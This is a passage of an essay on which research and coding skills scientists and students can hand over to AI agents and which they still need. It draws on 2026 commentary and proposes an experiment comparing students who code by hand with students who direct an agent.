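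Perhaps people will keep the job of choosing questions. In *The Age of the Architecton*, sampsonml argues that AI is turning technical competence into a commodity, leaving asking the right questions as a scientist's most valuable skill. Rakhlin, who is more cautious, tells universities to prepare for AI that is smarter than people in many and perhaps most parts of intellectual work, and warns them against defining valuable work as whatever AI can't do yet. Many defences of human skill rely on that definition, so each new model may weaken them.

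People seem likely to keep making part of the choice about what to research, whatever AI can do. An agent may be better at spotting which monsoon question has an answer, but whether public money should go to forecasts for farmers or to flood maps for a city depends on whose needs come first. The people affected have a claim to decide that, and they don't need to be able to write a regression to do so. This argument supports keeping human control over research priorities, but it supports preserving only a little of the problem-solving skill that Boos was talking about.

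A better reason to keep the skill is that scientists are responsible for the advice they give the public. Suppose a town asks a climate scientist how high to build a flood wall, and she sends a figure that an agent calculated. At a public meeting, an engineer asks whether the answer would change if the region included less of the sea. The scientist needs her own reason to trust the figure, because if she relies only on the agent's explanation, her signature gives the town no further assurance. She doesn't have to have written the code, just as engineers sign off on designs they tested with software they couldn't have written.

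The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Thinking Is Outsourced* (2026) offers the practical rule that a researcher who can't explain the central argument without looking at the AI's output doesn't own the work. Many scientists would have failed this test before AI, since co-authors of large papers often can't explain one another's sections, though they could ask the colleague who wrote them.

Rakhlin's list of what students should learn fits this kind of responsibility well. He wants them to be able to formulate problems, audit what models produce, reproduce results and defend their choices. He also thinks the fundamentals may become more valuable because using AI well depends on them.

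### Which skills students could drop

Losing a skill is less alarming than it sounds in headlines about AI making people stupid. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic cognitive abilities. A scientist who forgets the command for a map projection has lost a small skill, but that alone is not evidence that her thinking has declined.

Some skills seem safe to drop. ole (2026), in *Research Software Engineers and generative AI*, writes that the core of a research programmer's job has always been helping scientists solve hard problems, not writing code by hand, and that learning new things quickly matters more than mastering any one tool. Kucharski, in *Don’t 'never-skill' yourself with AI*, says that he now has AI draw his plots and gets no better at drawing them. He may have lost very little if he can still tell a misleading plot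 from a good one.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, goes further in *What does it mean to understand what we built?* (2026). He thinks trying to understand code line by line keeps people from understanding what a whole system does. His examples include the Lorenz system, three short equations from a simplified model of convection. Nobody could guess from reading the equations that they behave chaotically. He wants engineers to concentrate on a system's properties. For the averaging code, one property is that warming the polar band alone by 1°C must raise the global average by 0.13°C. A scientist could check that without knowing any Python, though she would still need to know the geometry.

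Skills can usefully be sorted by whether a mistake would be obvious. If a student forgets a bracket, the program stops and she or an agent fixes it. If she forgets that the Earth is round, the program still runs and prints a wrong answer, 1.83°C. Students can therefore safely forget syntax and how to convert file formats or adjust a plot's layout, but they should still be able to estimate sizes, know what the data represent, choose a comparison and recognise an implausible result.

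The division is fairly firm at those extremes but much less so in between. Unit conversions used to fail silently, but a good library can now block attempts to add metres to millimetres, so that skill has moved toward the safe end. Statistical tests could move the same way if agents become reliable at counting how many tests they have tried.

It is even less clear which skills students need to learn the others. The Scholarly Kitchen lists code troubleshooting as a task that is safe to hand over to AI. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers without AI had their largest learning advantage over AI users in debugging. Students may therefore need to debug code themselves even if working scientists don't. Similarly, calculators can do any multiplication, but the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* warns that pupils who can't quickly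 recall basic number facts may struggle with harder mathematics later.

In an account published by Boston University, a student who works in public health described building a data pipeline with AI during an internship. The student could not meaningfully review the software part of it, despite knowing that reviewing was now the most important skill. In *AI for me not yet for thee*, Heiss asks how students will gain the expertise to judge AI's output if AI does their analyses in minutes, and he proposes deliberately putting some difficulty back into quantitative work. He wants experienced researchers to do some of this work too, so that they don't lose their own expertise, as the Polish doctors may have done.

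A department could test whether students need to learn to code by hand to spot faulty analyses. It could teach two groups the same climate science, have one write and debug its own analysis code while the other directs an AI agent, and later give both a set of finished analyses with hidden faults. If the second group found as many of the faults, students could stop learning to code by hand. The test should include a condition in which everyone has an agent, since graduates will have one at work. It should also count false alarms as well as faults found.
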